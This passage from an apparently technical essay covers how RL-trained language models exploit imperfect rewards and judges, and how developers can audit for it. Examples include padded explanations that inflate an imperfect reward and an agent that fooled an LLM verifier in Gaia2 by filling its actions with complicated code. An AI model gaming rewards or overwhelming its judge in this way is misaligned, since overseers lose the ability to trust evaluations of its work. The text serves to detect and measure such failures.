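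More recently, Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the failure as it developed during training. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of the policy's newly earned rubric credit that all three reference judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On a separate health benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and later lost a quarter of its gain, but nothing in its training reward indicated that training should stop.

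*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that responses whose reward had risen during training could be even more likely than others to fail a more reliable check. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training favours responses that exploit the checker over correct ones, even though both get the same reward.

### Comparing scores with the severity of damage

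*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studies a task whose true reward can be calculated exactly. A program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role, and a 4-billion-parameter model explains which features determined the decision. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so the researchers could work out which features mattered in every case.

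One imperfect reward checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, so a model can satisfy it by citing nearly every feature. By the end of training, this reward had reached 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. By contrast, two runs with the exact reward reached true scores of 0.838 and 0.905.

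To spot the problem before training, the researchers wrote explanations of known quality, some faithful, some padded and some wrong, and measured how often each reward scored the worse of two higher. The imperfect reward did so 21% of the time, and a reward that checked only the final decision did so 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. For a given rate of such errors, rewards that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much harm as those that underrated them.

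In a repeat of the training with different software and models, the imperfect reward did harm in all ten runs, but the loss was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally. So the test before training predicted the kind of failure better than its severity.

A developer could test the reward model by planting one error in an output, then two, then four, and checking that the score falls each time. If the score drops after the first edit and then stays flat, the reward model may be detecting the editing instead of the harm. The test also needs harmless edits. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, checked its automatic verifier with changes known to keep an answer valid as well as changes known to make it invalid. It also reports that an agent fooled an early version of the verifier by filling its actions with complicated code, which overwhelmed the language model acting as judge.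 Small edits to correct answers would be unlikely to include that trick.

### What can a small audit show?

To find flaws that nobody anticipated, a developer has to examine the policy's own outputs. In an audit, the best available judges look for flaws of any kind in a random sample of untouched outputs. Checking both the outputs the critic flagged and those it didn't shows how often it raises false alarms and what it misses. Experiments by Wu and colleagues showed that even realistic planted errors are no substitute for examining the policy's own outputs.

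*OptArgus* (2026) is a useful template because it tests an error detector for mathematical planning models separately on clean examples, planted errors and natural errors. For the natural set, experts in the field labelled 6,292 outputs that several language models produced on 484 problems. More detailed labels would have taken far more work.

A much smaller audit can still put an upper limit on the rate of missed flaws. If a share p of outputs contain a flaw that the critic missed, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 300 is (1 − p)^300, which is 5% when p is about 1%. Finding none therefore rules out a rate above about 1%, with 95% confidence. In general, when a sample of n outputs contains no missed flaws, the limit is about 3/n. Finding one missed flaw in 300 raises the limit to 1.6%, and finding three raises it to 2.6%.

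This puts an upper limit on the share of all outputs that contain a missed flaw, not on the share of flaws that the critic misses. If only 2% of outputs are flawed, a sample of 300 contains about six flawed ones. A critic that caught all six could still be missing up to 39% of flaws. Lowering that limit to 1% would require the critic to catch every flaw in about 300 flawed outputs, which would take a sample of about 15,000.

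The sample also has to come from the outputs that the developer will use. Suppose 1% of the policy's ordinary outputs have a flaw that makes the reward model score them above all unflawed outputs. If the developer uses the reward model to pick the best of 64 outputs, there is a 47% chance that at least one of them has the flaw and that a flawed output is therefore picked. An audit of ordinary outputs could pass even though nearly half of the selected outputs were flawed.

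A reward model may be easier to check by having judges compare the output it chose with a random one from the same group, without telling them which is which. If the reward model adds nothing, they will prefer its choice about half the time. With 300 comparisons, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points.

### Who can label the audit?

The limit of 1% assumes that the auditors notice every flaw. If they have only a 29% chance of noticing each one, roughly the rate at which BMJ reviewers found the major errors in their first paper, the limit rises to about 3.5%. Damaged outputs were supposed to avoid this reliance on people noticing flaws, but the audit still depends on it, on a smaller scale. Training may take tens of thousands of labels and an audit only a few hundred, so an expert could spend a whole day on each audited output.

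If experts still can't judge the work, a developer could check the policy with models that played no part in training. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, describes scoring a policy with the verifier that trained it and then with a panel of other verifiers. A policy that has only learned to satisfy its own verifier will pass the first test and fail the second. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of models from three companies, whose members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other. But the models on a panel can all make the same mistake, and the audit will then miss it.

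One audit isn't enough. *No Free Checker* points out that training against a verifier moves the policy towards outputs that the verifier gets wrong, so a correction made once stops holding after the next round. A developer who keeps choosing the policy that the panel rates highest is also optimising against the panel, and will eventually need a new panel.

Delayed outcomes can reveal errors that every judge shares. Events may prove a forecast wrong, or a clinical trial may show that a drug raises blood pressure when every model predicted it would lower it. The policy will have changed by then, but the developer can still check whether the current reward model ranks the old outputs correctly. The main weakness of relying on delayed outcomes is that people notice some failures much more easily than others. Users will complain about a program that crashes, but they may never notice that a report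 left out a promising treatment.

A developer can also keep an external check out of training and use it only for the audit. For example, they could train a critic on damaged code without running any tests, then use the tests to see how many natural bugs it misses. This would audit a lot of code with little effort, but applying the result to essays or research plans would require assuming that critics fail there in similar ways. For the climate simulation, checking that energy is conserved could audit thousands of outputs for that one kind of error, so the experts could spend their time on other kinds.
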